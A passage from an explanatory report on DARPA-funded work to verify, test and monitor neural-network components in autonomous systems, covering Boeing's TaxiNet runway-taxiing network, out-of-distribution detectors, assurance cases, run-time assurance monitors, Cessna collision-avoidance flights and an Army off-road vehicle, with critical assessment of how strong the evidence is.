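Plotting the scores against each condition revealed several causes of failure. TaxiNet consistently failed in dim early-morning light. It also steered the aircraft off the runway when a run began about 1,350 to 1,500 meters along it, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines.

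A third, less obvious problem was that the results were erratic on clear afternoons, although the images were bright and sharp. The team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the camera's view shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic results disappeared. This is strong evidence that the shadow was the cause, because nothing else changed between the two sets of runs.

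The team also reran the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. All of them then met the requirement, so the network was at fault, not the controller.

Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data. After the first round they learned the details, trained their own copy of TaxiNet and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from that copy, although the original behaved similarly.

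Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network three times, with the same number of images each time:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of all the conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of all the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Sample with extra images of the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

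The improvement came from more varied images, since the number of images stayed the same. The last two networks are hard to tell apart on safety, because the gap between 0.6% and 0.5% is only about four runs if each network had about 4,000. The last network also did worse than the other two on the rest of the runway, and at the intersection it still typically strayed several meters from the centerline.

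Continuing to train an existing network was less successful. The team started with the network that met the requirement in 82% of runs and trained it further with 20% more images. Its success rate rose to 85% with general images but fell to 73% with images of the intersection alone. A repair can evidently cause new failures elsewhere, so engineers have to repeat all the tests after each repair. Fremont and colleagues called the remaining 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, but noted that Boeing never intended to deploy this prototype.

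### What a clean search would establish

If a later version of TaxiNet passed all 4,000 random runs, a standard statistical rule would give 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 3 runs in 4,000, or about one in 1,300. Each run lasts 30 seconds, so that version could still fail about once every 11 hours of taxiing.

Even that bound would hold only for conditions drawn in the proportions that the Scenic program specifies, and it would not cover snow, a dirty lens or a parked truck. A search directed toward failures usually finds them sooner, but its runs are not a random sample, so the rule does not apply if it finds none. A proof over the same conditions would also rule out narrow faults like the one that 21 tests of the toy braking network missed.

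VerifAI had the advantage of testing TaxiNet with full-size images and a detailed simulation of the aircraft. The Stanford proofs about taxiing replaced the camera with an image generator and apply to a much smaller network that receives only 128 grayscale pixels.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Neither testing nor proof covers conditions that nobody thought to include, so the program also funded monitors that detect them during operation. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020), from Vanderbilt, presents two detectors that score how much each new image differs from the training images. One uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so the reconstruction error serves as the score. The other uses a network that maps familiar images close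 to a central point, and the score is the distance from that point.

A raw score means little until there is something to compare it with. *Conformal* methods supply this by setting aside *calibration* images, which come from familiar conditions but play no part in training. The detector then calculates a p-value:

p = (number of calibration images at least as strange as the new one) / (number of calibration images)

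Cai and Koutsoukos used 2,040 calibration images in their main experiment. If 51 of them are at least as strange as the new image, p is 51/2,040, or 0.025. For an image from familiar conditions, p is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An alarm set to go off whenever p is below 0.05 would therefore go off for about 5% of familiar images, or about once a second for a camera that takes 20 images a second.

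To avoid this, the detectors combine many p-values by multiplying together one factor for each:

factor = ε × p^(ε − 1), with ε between 0 and 1

With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5, a p-value of 0.25 gives 1, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. For independent p-values from familiar images, the factors average 1, so the product does not tend to grow. Statisticians call this a *martingale*. Ten p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the product to almost ten million. The detectors average the product over all values of ε, so nobody has to choose one.

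The autoencoder version makes several slightly different reconstructions of each image and multiplies their factors. For each image, it then adds the logarithm of the product to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, without letting the total fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The other version multiplies the factors of the last 5 to 20 images.

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both on a simulated car that brakes from 90 to 100 kilometers per hour for a stopped vehicle about 100 meters ahead. A network estimates the distance from camera images, and its training images contained only light rain. In one run with heavier rain, its error reached almost 11 meters and the car hit the vehicle.

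The test had 200 runs, of which 92 included heavier rain. The detectors caught all 92 and raised between zero and two false alarms in the other 108, depending on the settings. The average delay was 12 to 21 images, or roughly 0.6 to 1 second. At 90 kilometers per hour, the car travels 15 to 26 meters in that time.

These results are promising but probably overstate performance somewhat. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 images, and they do not describe using separate runs for that search. Rain was also the only change they tested with this system. The autoencoder version took 75 milliseconds per image at its slowest setting, but a new image arrived every 50 milliseconds. The other version took only about 2 milliseconds per image.

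#### When the statistical assumption fails

The conformal guarantee about false alarms depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the new examples and the calibration examples would be equally probable in any order. Images from a moving vehicle break this assumption because each one closely resembles the one before. If one familiar image looks a little strange, the next dozen probably will too, and the detector counts them as separate pieces of evidence.

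Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the product would keep growing over a long sequence even in familiar conditions, so the second detector considers only a short window. They argue that consecutive images differ mainly by random noise if the camera captures them much faster than the scene changes. That is not always true, since in one run under familiar conditions a speed-limit sign lowered the p-values until the car had passed it. A shadow could stay in a taxiing aircraft's view for much longer.

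The autoencoder version has a related weakness, because its ten reconstructions all come from one image, so their p-values are not independent. For both detectors, the claim of a low false-alarm rate therefore depends on the measured results, not the theorem.

Unfamiliar images are not always dangerous. In a second experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos painted misleading lines on a simulated road. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. Lin, Dutta and colleagues make this their main objection to such detectors in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025). They changed the gravity and the pole in a simulated cart-and-pole system. In many of the new settings, the controller kept the pole upright even though the motion looked nothing like the training data.

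Their alternative predicts the vehicle's path and raises an alarm if that path comes too close to violating a safety requirement. The margin for error widens after each wrong prediction and narrows slightly after each correct one. This method, *adaptive conformal prediction*, does not require exchangeable data. The share of wrong predictions approaches a chosen target in the long run, whatever the data.

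The guarantee holds only over the long run, which can be too long for a vehicle. With a target of 5% and a typical adjustment of 0.01 per step, the formula allows the share of misses to be as much as 9.6 percentage points off target after 1,000 predictions. The monitor also assumes exact knowledge of the vehicle's position and of every obstacle. The taxiing system doesn't have this knowledge, which is why it needs TaxiNet.

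### Putting a number on assurance

The team from SGT, a contractor at NASA Research Park in California that became part of KBR, wanted a probability that could go into an assurance case. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) started with the network alone. It used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, to predict TaxiNet's error on an image.

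In familiar conditions, 68% of the actual errors fell within one predicted standard deviation and 91% within two. The ideal figures are 68% and 95%, so the model was reasonably accurate. In fog and at 6 pm, its uncertainty rose noticeably, and the team concluded that neither the network nor the model could be trusted in those conditions. Even in one run at noon in clear weather, the uncertainty was high for about the first 350 images, and some errors fell outside the predicted range.

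An aircraft can stray from the centerline even when its network is accurate, so the 2020 study estimated the probability that the aircraft was within 2 meters of the centerline. The team used a *dynamic Bayesian network*, a probabilistic model of how variables depend on each other and on their values a moment earlier. It combines TaxiNet's estimates, the current image, the previous position and the output of a detector for unusual images to calculate the probability that the aircraft is in each of nine intervals across the runway. It also forecasts these probabilities about two seconds ahead.

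In one simulated run, the model estimated a probability of about 95% that the aircraft was within 2 meters. The team treated the claim "the aircraft is taxiing safely" as no longer valid once the probability of being farther out reached 30%. Boeing's engineers helped choose this threshold, which had to limit the risk of leaving the runway without stopping the aircraft too often. Software then translated the probability into a command to stop, slow down or continue.

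This is the core of a *dynamic assurance case*, in which the aircraft's computer recalculates the support for the centerline claim while the aircraft taxis. Asaadi and colleagues thought it made more sense for people to revise the written argument between missions, and they left the link between that argument and the recalculated number for later work.

They compared the model's warnings with those from TaxiNet's own estimates, using simulated conditions that neither had seen. In the table, an excursion is a moment when the aircraft was more than 2 meters from the centerline. A false alarm is a warning when it was not:

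| Training of TaxiNet | Test conditions | Excursions detected: TaxiNet / model | False alarms: TaxiNet / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 95% / 100% | 15% / 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 87% / 100% | 17% / 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 85% / 100% | 13% / 0% |
| Clear mornings and clear afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% / 99% | 0% / 20% |
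| Clear mornings and clear afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 20% / 80% | 0% / 2% |

The most striking result came from the overcast midday test, where TaxiNet's own estimates missed almost every excursion. The model caught almost all of them but also raised many false alarms.

The main objection is that the 95% is a probability calculated by the model, not an observed frequency, so it is only as reliable as the model. Checking it would require collecting all the moments when the model gives 95% and counting how often the aircraft was within 2 meters. The study tested only whether the 30% threshold separated good moments from bad ones. The model also learned from about 37,000 images from the same simulator that supplied the tests, so its perfect scores are weak evidence of how it would perform on a real runway. Asaadi and colleagues accept that the measure's validity depends on the data and statistical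 methods behind it.

The team designed part of the model to spread its probability evenly over the nine intervals when its inputs do not resemble its data. Seven of the nine lie within 2 meters of the centerline, so an even spread gives only a 22% chance that the aircraft is farther out, which is below the 30% that triggers a stop. Unless another part of the model raised that figure, the model would not trigger a stop even when it had no information about the aircraft's position.

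### Deriving what the network must get right

All of these methods estimate how often the network fails. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead analyzed the rest of the taxiing system to determine which of the network's mistakes it could tolerate. The team came from KBR at NASA Ames, Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing.

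Boeing supplied two safety properties. The aircraft must stay within 8 meters of the centerline, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the runway's. The team replaced the controller and the aircraft's motion with simple models with a finite number of states. In the coarsest version, the aircraft is in the left, middle or right part of the taxiway and points left, straight or right.

The analysis has four steps:

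1. Check that the system is safe if every estimate is correct. If it is not, the fault lies in the controller.
2. Remove the camera and the network, and allow any estimate at any time.
3. Work backward from the unsafe states to find every estimate that would make a violation unavoidable.
4. Forbid those estimates and allow all others.

The result is the *weakest assumption*, the least demanding condition on the network's outputs that keeps the whole system safe. If the aircraft is more than 2.7 meters to the right and points more than about 12 degrees to the right, it has to turn left. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller do that: "right and pointing right", "right and pointing straight", and "middle and pointing right". Only the first is correct, but the other two are equally safe.

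These rules partly solve the problem of the missing specification, because engineers can now say which answers are acceptable for an image taken from a known position. Păsăreanu and colleagues reported that Boeing was using the rules to help write requirements for the network. Proving that the network satisfies the rules for every possible image is still infeasible, so for now they are mainly useful for testing and training.

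The assumption can also serve as a monitor. An aircraft's true position is not available during operation, so the team derived a stricter version that uses only the sequence of estimates. This monitor has seven states in the coarsest model. With 303 possible estimates, it has 301 states and took 82 seconds to derive. A separate tool confirmed that the modeled system never violates either safety property when the monitor is active.

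The monitor keeps the system safe by aborting. To estimate how soon it would abort, the team used error rates from Boeing's 11,108 test images, a technique from *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). When the aircraft was in the left part of the taxiway, the network placed it in the middle in 68% of cases. The probability of an abort approached 100% over time for both networks in the study, but more slowly for the more accurate one.

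In the model, an abort ends the run, but a moving aircraft needs a safe way to stop, which a run-time assurance system is meant to provide. The guarantee also depends on the model's simplified motion, in which one turn can move the aircraft from the middle of the taxiway to its right side.

### Work on the taxiing system since 2025

Average error rates can hide the conditions in which a network performs worst. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided Boeing's test images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones.

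They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft would stray too far during two periods of 20 steps each, assuming at least a 90% chance that it started centered and straight. The probability was 3% if both periods were bright, 32% if the light faded after the first, and 55% if both were dark. A single model built from all the images gave 31%, which is far too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

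The calculation still treats errors at successive steps as independent, given the position and lighting. If a shadow or a patch of worn paint causes the same error many times in a row, the true risk could be quite different from the calculated risk. Separating bright conditions from dark ones removes one source of repeated errors, but engineers have to identify each source before they can separate it.

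*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal methods to the choice of action. Its version of the taxiing system replaces the single estimate with a set of possible positions and headings, calibrated to be large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A *shield* then permits only actions that are acceptable for every member of the set. For example, if the aircraft might be in the middle or on the left, the shield permits a left turn only if it would be safe from both places.

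In the case study, this shield lowered the probability of reaching an unsafe state, compared with a shield that takes every estimate as correct. But a large set may leave no permitted action, in which case a person has to take over or the aircraft has to stop. The 95% figure also depends on exchangeability, which the shield can undermine because changing the aircraft's actions changes which positions and images come up, and these may no longer match the calibration data.

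The team's theorem about complete journeys applies only when perception is perfect and the aircraft always has a permitted action. If each permitted action carries a risk of at most λ, the theorem guarantees that the total risk over *n* steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. When λ is 0.1%, this upper bound is 63% after 1,000 steps.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) improves the proof-based approach by replacing the camera with a better image generator. Earlier generators varied their images with random numbers that had no physical meaning, so nobody could say which real conditions a proof covered. The new generator uses physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. On the taxiing system, a version with 50,000 parameters reproduced unseen simulator images more accurately than the earlier study's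 2.8-million-parameter generator.

Other researchers had already verified the taxiing system with the older generator, so Akinwande and colleagues tried their proof method on an emergency braking problem. They divided its starting states into 10,000 cells. The best previous method had left 38% of them undecided. The new method, again with an older generator, proved 6,536 safe and found a violation in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours of GPU time for grayscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. With color images and the new kind of generator, the method decided just over 80% of the cells in 550 hours.

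The new generator learned from simulated images, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera.

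## Tests on aircraft

Nobody could prove that TaxiNet would read every runway image correctly, so Collins Aerospace tried to make the network's mistakes harmless by adding monitors that can slow or stop the aircraft. Its engineers applied this design to taxiing in Phase 1 and later adapted it for a neural network that plans a Cessna's route around other aircraft in flight.

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, calls for evidence that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. Darren Cofer, who led the Collins team, conceded in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) that engineers could not yet rule out unintended behavior in a neural network. Under the team's design, the network "may still contain surprises", but the monitors should keep them from affecting the aircraft's safety.

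### The pattern in ASTM F3269

The design follows F3269, a standard from ASTM International, which publishes technical standards for many industries. Collins used the first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). The standard applies to *complex functions*, which are too difficult to certify by conventional methods. In the taxiing system, the complex function is the neural network. The second edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), defines four parts that surround it:

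- The input manager checks incoming data for consistency before the other parts use it.
- The safety monitor watches the complex function, the behavior of the aircraft, or both.
- The recovery function produces commands that keep the aircraft in a safe state.
- The switch passes on commands from whichever source the monitor selects.

The monitor can return control to the complex function once that function behaves acceptably again. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the simplex architecture of 1998, in which a simple, trusted controller protects a more capable one. The 2021 edition of the standard also allows a person to serve as the complex function. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes run-time safeguards for a human pilot in an F-16.

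Manufacturers like this arrangement because they can improve the network after certification with few changes to the approval. However, the proof of safety then depends entirely on the surrounding parts. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these parts need the same level of assurance as the function they protect. If a steering error could destroy the aircraft, the monitor and the fallback must meet the strict requirements that the network could not.

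For every condition in which the network operates, engineers need a monitor that can detect misbehavior and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must add it or prohibit the aircraft from operating in that condition.

### How the taxiing system decides to stop

Collins mainly monitored the aircraft's position on the runway, using estimates that do not come from the network:

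| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up GPS velocity over time to estimate the distance from the centerline | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted centerline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate; also to correct the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate | When the other two position monitors are unavailable |
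| Confidence | Judges whether the camera image resembles the training data | To let the aircraft recover after it has slowed or stopped |

The inertial monitor comes last among the position monitors because its errors grow fastest, so inertial measurements can fill only short gaps in the other data. A constant GPS velocity error of 0.05 meters per second puts the estimated position off by 0.5 meters after ten seconds and 3 meters after a minute. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 meters per second squared also puts it off by 0.5 meters after ten seconds, but by 18 meters after a minute.

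A *monitor selector* continually chooses the position estimate with the highest confidence. A *contingency manager* then issues a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command, based on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked.

An invented example shows why the stopping point matters. Suppose an aircraft must stay within 8 meters of the centerline. It taxis at 10 meters per second, heads 5 degrees away from the runway's direction and can brake at 1 meter per second squared. If it keeps that heading, it needs 50 meters to stop and drifts 4.4 meters sideways, so the command to halt must come before it is 3.6 meters from the centerline. At half the speed, it drifts only 1.1 meters while stopping, and the command can come as late as 6.9 meters from the centerline.

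SLOW therefore allows time for the network to correct its estimate and for the monitors' estimates to become more certain. It also prevents some unnecessary stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft could obstruct others. ASTM asks manufacturers to limit false alarms because they erode users' confidence. It also suggests treating repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign of a faulty complex function.

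### Which parts the team verified

The Collins team modeled the system in AADL, a language for describing the hardware and software of embedded systems, and used a tool called AGREE to check *contracts* between the parts. A contract specifies what a part assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. For example, the contingency manager might assume that the position estimate is accurate to within a meter and guarantee a HALT command before the aircraft gets too close to the edge. AGREE can prove that the whole system meets its requirement if every part satisfies its contract.

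That proof does not show that the parts meet their contracts. For the monitor selector and the contingency manager, the team addressed this through synthesis, in which software generated both parts from formal specifications, along with a proof of correctness. Cofer made a weaker claim about the monitors, describing their traditional algorithms as "verified (or verifiable)". Even a verified algorithm depends on its sensors, and no proof about software can establish how accurate a GPS receiver will be on a particular runway.

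The team built its assurance case with Resolute, a tool that ties the argument to the architecture model. The argument rests on the variety of monitors, the proofs for the synthesized parts, and the rules for slowing and stopping. The team also exported the assurance case to AdvoCATE, an assurance case tool from NASA and SGT. The assurance case organizes the evidence but does not itself prove that the aircraft will stay on the runway.

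### A deliberate fault

To test the safeguards, the team needed a network that would fail on demand. It trained one only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The design responds to such a fault in several steps:

1. The network misjudges the aircraft's position because the noon images differ from its training images.
2. The controller acts on the wrong estimate and steers the aircraft away from the centerline.
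3. The position monitor detects the growing error without using the network's output.
4. The contingency manager calculates where the aircraft would stop and orders SLOW when that point comes too close to the limit.
5. If slowing is not enough, it orders HALT and the aircraft brakes to a stop.

Cofer reported that the system issued SLOW and HALT commands based on the predicted position, and that the intervention kept the aircraft safe. For comparison, the team took a network trained only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, with and without the safeguards. According to Collins Aerospace, the Phase 1 demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Neither its account nor Cofer's slides give the number of runs, the distances from the centerline or the delay before each intervention.

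The choice of fault also favored the monitors, because unfamiliar lighting causes errors in a network but doesn't affect GPS. A harder test would have combined poor images with a GPS failure. The vision monitor also depends on a camera, so the same shadow or missing paint could cause errors in both it and the network, leaving only inertial measurements if GPS had failed too.

### Can the safeguards be simpler than the network?

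Run-time assurance saves effort only if the monitors and the fallback are easier to verify than the network. Cofer listed this as a potential problem with the approach and asked whether engineers can define such safeguards.

In taxiing, most of the safeguards' work, such as adding up velocities and applying the brakes, is much simpler than the network's task of interpreting a camera image. GPS can reveal the network's dangerous errors without being precise enough to replace it, because catching such errors takes less precision than steering. A position estimate that may be wrong by 2 meters can protect an 8-meter limit, but it cannot keep the aircraft within 1.5 meters of the centerline, as Boeing required. The network is most useful where GPS is unavailable, but the safeguards are also weakest there.

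The confidence monitor can be as hard to certify as the network, because detectors of unfamiliar images are usually trained models themselves. Collins reduced this problem by using the monitor to help the aircraft recover from an intervention, while other monitors tracked its position.

Deciding when to switch to the fallback is also difficult. Under one common rule, the system simulates the network's control a short way ahead and switches if the simulation reaches an unsafe state. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) show in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that this can be too late, because inertia and delays may already have made an accident unavoidable. To be safe, the system must switch before the vehicle leaves the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback can still prevent a violation.

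Collins's check of the predicted stopping point follows the same principle, because it tests whether braking would still work. The check needs an accurate estimate of braking performance, which a wet runway would change. Miller and colleagues show that a rule based on the recoverable set can be too cautious, interrupting the untrusted controller when it would have remained safe.

### Taxi tests in Phase 1

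The air teams tested their tools on two Boeing platforms, a small test aircraft and a simulator called Iron Bird. Engineers normally use the term "iron bird" for a ground rig with real aircraft equipment, and Boeing's version ran with X-Plane. DARPA described three situations:

- **Centerline tracking.** The aircraft had to follow the runway's centerline. DARPA gave no separate result for this task, but wrote that the tools detected anomalies that could make a learned component misbehave, and that operations remained safe.
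- **An obstacle on the runway.** In the live test, the tools detected an obstacle while the aircraft was taxiing. A safety method then planned a route around it, and the aircraft followed that route.
- **A degraded camera feed.** The tools detected noise or an obstruction in the camera's images. The safety method stopped the aircraft until it could safely resume.

The different responses make sense because a system with a working camera can search for a clear path around an obstacle, while one with a blocked camera may be unable to detect whether any path is clear. The work behind these tests included an "eyes-closed" safety kernel, which detects an abnormal input and selects a safe response.

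DARPA's account shows that the tools ran on a moving aircraft and produced sensible responses at least once each. DARPA did not publish the number of runs or any figures for speeds, stopping distances, missed detections or false alarms, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. It also credited the responses to "assurance methods" in general, so its account does not show how much Collins's monitors contributed to the live results.

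DARPA described the technologies as "provably enhancing system safety", a stronger claim than the test results justify. A proof about the contingency manager's logic covers only one part of the system, and a successful detour around an obstacle is a single observation. In the same announcement, Neema said more cautiously that important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment. Phase 2 was to cover more hazards and make the methods more robust to changes in the environment.

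### Training a network to avoid other aircraft

In Phase 2, the work on aircraft moved from the ground to collision avoidance in flight, where the aircraft can't simply stop. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the network that Boeing developed for a Cessna 208 Grand Caravan, a single-engine turboprop. The network changes the Cessna's course to keep it a safe horizontal distance from another aircraft, the *intruder*, and then returns it to its original route.

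The team trained the network by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and learns from the resulting rewards. The simulation was a two-dimensional world measuring 20 by 20 kilometers. Each training run began with both aircraft on a circle, pointed at its center so that their paths would cross. The network's eight inputs were the speeds and headings of the two aircraft, and the distances and directions to the intruder and the goal. Training took about a million runs, equivalent to three years of flying.

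The simulated Cessna was deliberately limited to turning at 3 degrees per second, while the real aircraft can manage 5. At 60 meters per second, the tightest simulated turn has a radius of about 1,150 meters, compared with about 690 meters for the real aircraft. The real Cessna should therefore be able to follow a route that the simulated one can fly, but this does not guarantee that the route avoids the intruder.

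Osipychev and colleagues found that connecting the network directly to the aircraft's controls was unreliable and caused oscillations. They instead ran the network repeatedly in the simple simulation and recorded the resulting path as 20 waypoints, spaced 20 seconds apart. The last waypoint comes from the original route. The Cessna's existing controller then follows the waypoints and corrects for differences between the simulated and real aircraft. The calculation takes less than 60 milliseconds. Waypoints are also easier to check, because a monitor can examine the complete plan before the aircraft flies it.

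In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the network avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time, which leaves at least 200 failures. Most of the failures began with the aircraft so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable, so the 98% may understate the network's performance. Even so, Osipychev and colleagues called the number of failures relatively high and said the network needs a separate safety layer.

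The team also examined four encounters closely, with an intruder crossing from the left, crossing from the right, approaching head-on or flying the same course. In each, the controller followed the planned path and corrected errors in distance and arrival time. These results probably come from Boeing's detailed simulator, because the team left its flight data for a separate paper.

### The Cessna flights

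The live demonstration took place in 2021 at Grant County International Airport, near Moses Lake, Washington. The intruder was a real aircraft. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) identifies the test aircraft as BOE8BX and the intruder as BOE8BA. The test aircraft received the intruder's position over ADS-B, a radio system that aircraft use to broadcast their locations.

When the two aircraft were on course for a conflict, an alert went to both the neural network and a backup planner. Each produced an avoidance plan. Collins's run-time assurance software predicted the paths of both aircraft and assessed whether each plan would keep them far enough apart. A plan selector then chose one of the two plans, and the aircraft's autonomy software carried it out.

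This fallback is much more complex than a pair of brakes because the backup planner has to solve the same problem as the network by other means. The question about the simplicity of the safeguards is therefore harder to answer here than it was for taxiing. The selector also needs at least one good plan to choose from, and there is none when an encounter begins too close for any maneuver to work, as many of the failures in simulation did.

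The monitor's result depends on the predicted path of the intruder. Collins's stated goal was to ensure separation under given assumptions about how other traffic behaves. In Boeing's training simulation, the intruder never changes its plans or reacts to the Cessna. If the monitor uses the same assumption, a sudden turn by the intruder could invalidate both the plan and the monitor's check of it.

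The Boeing paper does not report the number of flights or encounters, the distances between the aircraft, or how often the monitor intervened. In 2022, Cofer and colleagues presented a conference paper on the flight test, but Cofer's 2023 slides show the architecture without flight results. The slides also list tests with a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network, but give no figures for them. Neither the Boeing paper nor the slides show whether the backup ever took over in flight.

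### A proof attempt after the flights

Engineers from Collins and Boeing later analyzed one of the project's networks with Marabou. According to Cofer, they confirmed that, as expected, the network always turns away from an intruder that is flying in the same direction and less than 2,750 meters away. But they also found that it can fail to turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum permitted distance.

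The engineers analyzed only the moment when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 meters apart, the minimum distance in training, because a full closed-loop proof would have required a model of the whole encounter. The distance shrinks if the Cessna closes in faster than the intruder moves away. If both fly at the same speed, this reduces to comparing two angles, a linear condition that Marabou can check.

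The network can turn the Cessna by up to 3 degrees in each one-second step. The two headings must therefore be within 3 degrees of each other for the network's choice to determine whether the distance to the intruder shrinks. Marabou found violations for every direction to the intruder that the engineers tried.

After one of these violations, the network would have many chances to correct its course, because two aircraft with equal speeds and nearly equal headings approach each other at only a few meters per second and would need several minutes to cover 2,000 meters. The results of a second set of checks are more worrying. The engineers wrote down the response they expected in six situations, including a head-on approach and an intruder overtaking from behind, and the network could respond differently in five of them.

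They concluded that training had rarely reached the critical situations, which is also why random simulation could miss them. The network they analyzed had 64 units in each of its two hidden layers, compared with 256 in the one Osipychev and colleagues describe. The project produced several versions of the network, so the counterexamples may not apply to all of them.

### How strong the evidence is

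The aircraft work combined three kinds of evidence:

| | Taxiing | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | The monitor selector and contingency manager meet their specifications | One analyzed network turns away from a close intruder flying in the same direction |
| Monitored | Position, predicted stopping point, similarity of images to the training data | Predicted separation under the network's plan and the backup plan |
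| Only observed | A detour around an obstacle, a stop after the camera feed degraded | Flights with a second aircraft, 98% success in simulated encounters |

Only a large number of flights could have confirmed the 98% success rate. By the same statistical rule as for TaxiNet's simulated runs, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 2% would take about 150 flawless encounters. Flight tests are better at exposing problems that a simulation leaves out, such as radio delays or a controller that cannot follow the planned path.

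The test conditions were also favorable. The Cessna demonstration involved one intruder that broadcast its position over ADS-B, so it did not test the system against aircraft without ADS-B. The taxi tests used problems that the program had set in advance, so the teams could prepare for them.

All the evaluators belonged to the program. Boeing ran the tests and trained the collision-avoidance network. Collins built the monitors, chose the faults in its taxiing demonstration and reported the outcome. However, Boeing's researchers published the network's failures, and Collins helped find more after the flights. That openness makes their accounts more credible, but an outside evaluator would still need the flight records to check how well the safeguards worked.

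## Tests on ground and underwater vehicles

DARPA published no measurements from the Phase 1 ground and undersea demonstrations. The best public evidence of whether proofs hold on real hardware comes from a smaller experiment at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers there proved that several neural networks would steer a model racing car safely through a hallway, then tested the networks on the car and counted the crashes.

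### The Army's MRZR

HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, worked with the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center to test its tools on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. The vehicle had to follow a planned path and steer around obstacles.

It found the obstacles with *lidar*, a sensor that measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Each scan produces a cloud of points, and a learned component labeled every point as ground or non-ground. In the simplest case, slope is enough to tell them apart. If neighboring points are 1 meter apart horizontally and 0.1 meters apart in height, the slope is about 6 degrees, and a vehicle can probably drive over it. If they are 0.05 meters apart horizontally and 0.5 meters apart in height, the slope is about 84 degrees, so they probably belong to a wall or a tree. Rough terrain produces many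 cases in between. In November 2020, Serrano, Warren and Nogin of HRL credited HRL's Assured Autonomy contract in a patent application on small networks for this task, titled *Neural Network Architecture For Small Lidar Processing Networks For Slope Estimation*.

HRL Laboratories' *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* (2018) describes the proof method, in which engineers write down the driving algorithm, a physical model of the vehicle and a safety specification, such as not skidding off the road. They then prove that the vehicle can't violate the specification if it follows the algorithm and behaves as modeled. The proof relies on assumptions about conditions such as tire friction, and monitors check those assumptions during the drive.

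The monitors matter because a proof may assume more friction than the ground provides. A vehicle braking from 10 meters per second needs about 7 meters to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.7, but 17 meters if it is 0.3. A proof that assumes a coefficient of 0.7 and a gap of 10 meters remains mathematically correct on a muddy track, but it no longer applies to the vehicle. HRL's monitor on the MRZR measured how far the system deviated from the mathematical model. A monitor that relies only on the vehicle's motion cannot detect mud until the vehicle has started to slide.

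According to DARPA, the work went through three stages:

1. HRL used its tools to identify scenarios in which an AI system might behave unexpectedly.
2. It ran those scenarios in a simulator and confirmed that they led to unsafe behavior.
3. It installed the tools and learned components on the MRZR, which drove the planned path and avoided obstacles.

The simulator runs are useful evidence that the tools can predict failures, but DARPA did not report that anyone reproduced those failures on the vehicle. The drive instead showed that the MRZR could complete the task with HRL's tools installed.

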